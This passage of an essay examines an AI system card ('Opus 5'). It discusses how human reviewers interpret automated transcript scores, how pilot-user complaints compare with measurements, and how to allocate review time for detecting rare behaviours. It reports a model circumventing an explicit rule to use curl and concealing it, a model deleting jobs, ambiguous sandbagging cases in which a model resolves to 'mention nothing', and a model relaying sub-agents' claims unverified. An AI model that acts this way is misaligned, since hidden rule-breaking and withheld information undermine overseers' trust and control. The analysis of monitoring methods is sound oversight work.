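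A screen could put this in the same category as the curl case, because in both the model argued its way around an explicit rule. Someone still has to decide how bad each one is. Fetching a web page may do no harm, while deleting jobs is hard to undo. But the user had asked for a cleanup, and nobody had asked the model to use curl. A reader might reasonably think the deletion was more dangerous and the use of curl more dishonest, since the model concealed it.

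People still need to read transcripts to interpret scores. In Anthropic's automated test sessions, the judge rates nearly every transcript on several dozen qualities, even those unlikely to apply, such as political propaganda in a conversation about personal finance. The average scores therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. If a score rises from 1.2 to 1.4 on a ten-point scale, someone has to read the transcripts to know whether the model has become slightly more irritating or has occasionally done something terrible.

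Readers may also have to decide that a case is ambiguous. Anthropic found two such transcripts when it checked Opus 5 for sandbagging. In one, the model was designing a way to evade screening of DNA orders when it noticed some limitations and possible fixes, decided they were outside the task, and resolved to "mention nothing about it". In the other, it described the answer it was about to give, then submitted one with a different setup. Either could be an ordinary lapse or a small deception. Anthropic concluded that it generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

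### Where pilot reports and measurements agreed

People who use a model for real work also suggest hypotheses, and readers can partly check how reliable those hypotheses are using the Opus 5 card. Anthropic does not say which pilot reports failed to match its measurements, so the comparisons below are inferred from results elsewhere in the card.

| What pilot users reported | What Anthropic measured or found elsewhere | Agreement |
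|---|---|---|
| A condescending tone, especially in earlier checkpoints | Slightly more condescension than in three other recent Claude models, but less than in earlier checkpoints | Close |
| Repeated reconsideration of answers | Long periods of indecision in some training rollouts | Close, but with no rate |
| Overconfident claims | The clearest concerning pattern in the training review, but the best score yet on a dedicated test | Mixed |
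| Too little investigation | The correct conclusion on every problem in a dedicated test | None |
| Doing less than the user asked | Frequently doing more than the user asked during training | Opposite |

The model's tone is the best example of informal reports being useful. Users noticed that the model was condescending and that earlier versions were worse, and the automated sessions supported both observations. Anthropic had only just started measuring condescension. It does not say whether the complaints prompted this, but without the new measure it would have had no score to compare them with.

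Anthropic's tests of overconfidence cover different things, so the evidence is mixed. In the dedicated test, a colleague gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar program, then asks for something similar. The model should read the documentation before running a command that could change the system. Opus 5 did this almost perfectly. It is therefore careful with unfamiliar commands, but it may still answer a factual question confidently and incorrectly.

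A separate quiz on 41 topics, which the model answers from memory, is closer to what users complained about. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. The model answered more often, and some of the extra answers were wrong. Anthropic plans to develop new ways of measuring overconfidence, which suggests that it doesn't consider the near-perfect score conclusive either.

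The investigation test has a similar weakness. The model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and misleading evidence makes a healthy machine look faulty. The correct decision is always to leave the machine alone, so a model can do well by being reluctant to act. Anthropic says this is why Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 without being more thorough. Opus 5's perfect result is therefore only weak evidence against outside users' impression that it had not looked into their requests properly.

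The last row may not be a contradiction, since a model can add tests nobody wanted and still leave part of the request unfinished. Coding tasks in training may also encourage extra work in a way that outside users' tasks do not.

In these comparisons, the complaints were better evidence that a problem existed than of how large it was. Where a complaint and a test disagreed, the test usually measured something narrower. This doesn't show that users are generally right, because Anthropic published only the main themes of their feedback and may have left out unfounded complaints.

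Pilot users can also notice problems before testing reveals them. When Mythos 5 reviewed the draft card, it pointed out that staff had reported Opus 5 passing on claims from AI agents it was directing without verifying them. Preliminary measurements suggested the same problem, but the draft did not discuss it, and Anthropic's automated sessions had only limited coverage of settings where the model directs other agents. Anthropic says it plans to include them in future.

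### Dividing the readers' time

The three readers could read for all these purposes without working longer. Of the 2,700 rollouts they read over six weeks, they might make 900 flagged rollouts, 1,700 random ones and 100 old ones with known faults, mixed in without labels.

With the screen assumed earlier, about 74 of the 900 flagged rollouts would be real cases. That is enough to see how the behavior varies and which cases are serious. By reading the flagged rollouts, staff would also learn how many are false alarms, so they could rewrite the screen's instructions.

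The 100 known faults would test how reliably the readers notice problems. The formula at the start of this section holds only if people recognize a behavior whenever it is on the page, which is optimistic for long or dense transcripts and for readers who have grown used to a model's habits. If the readers notice only 50 of the 100, the upper limit on the frequency of an unknown behavior doubles. For 1,700 clean random rollouts, it would rise from about 0.18% to about 0.35%, or roughly 5,300 rollouts in a run of 1.5 million.

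If a behavior occurs in 0.01% of rollouts and the screen does not recognize it, readers would have only about an 8% chance of noticing at least one case in the random sample.
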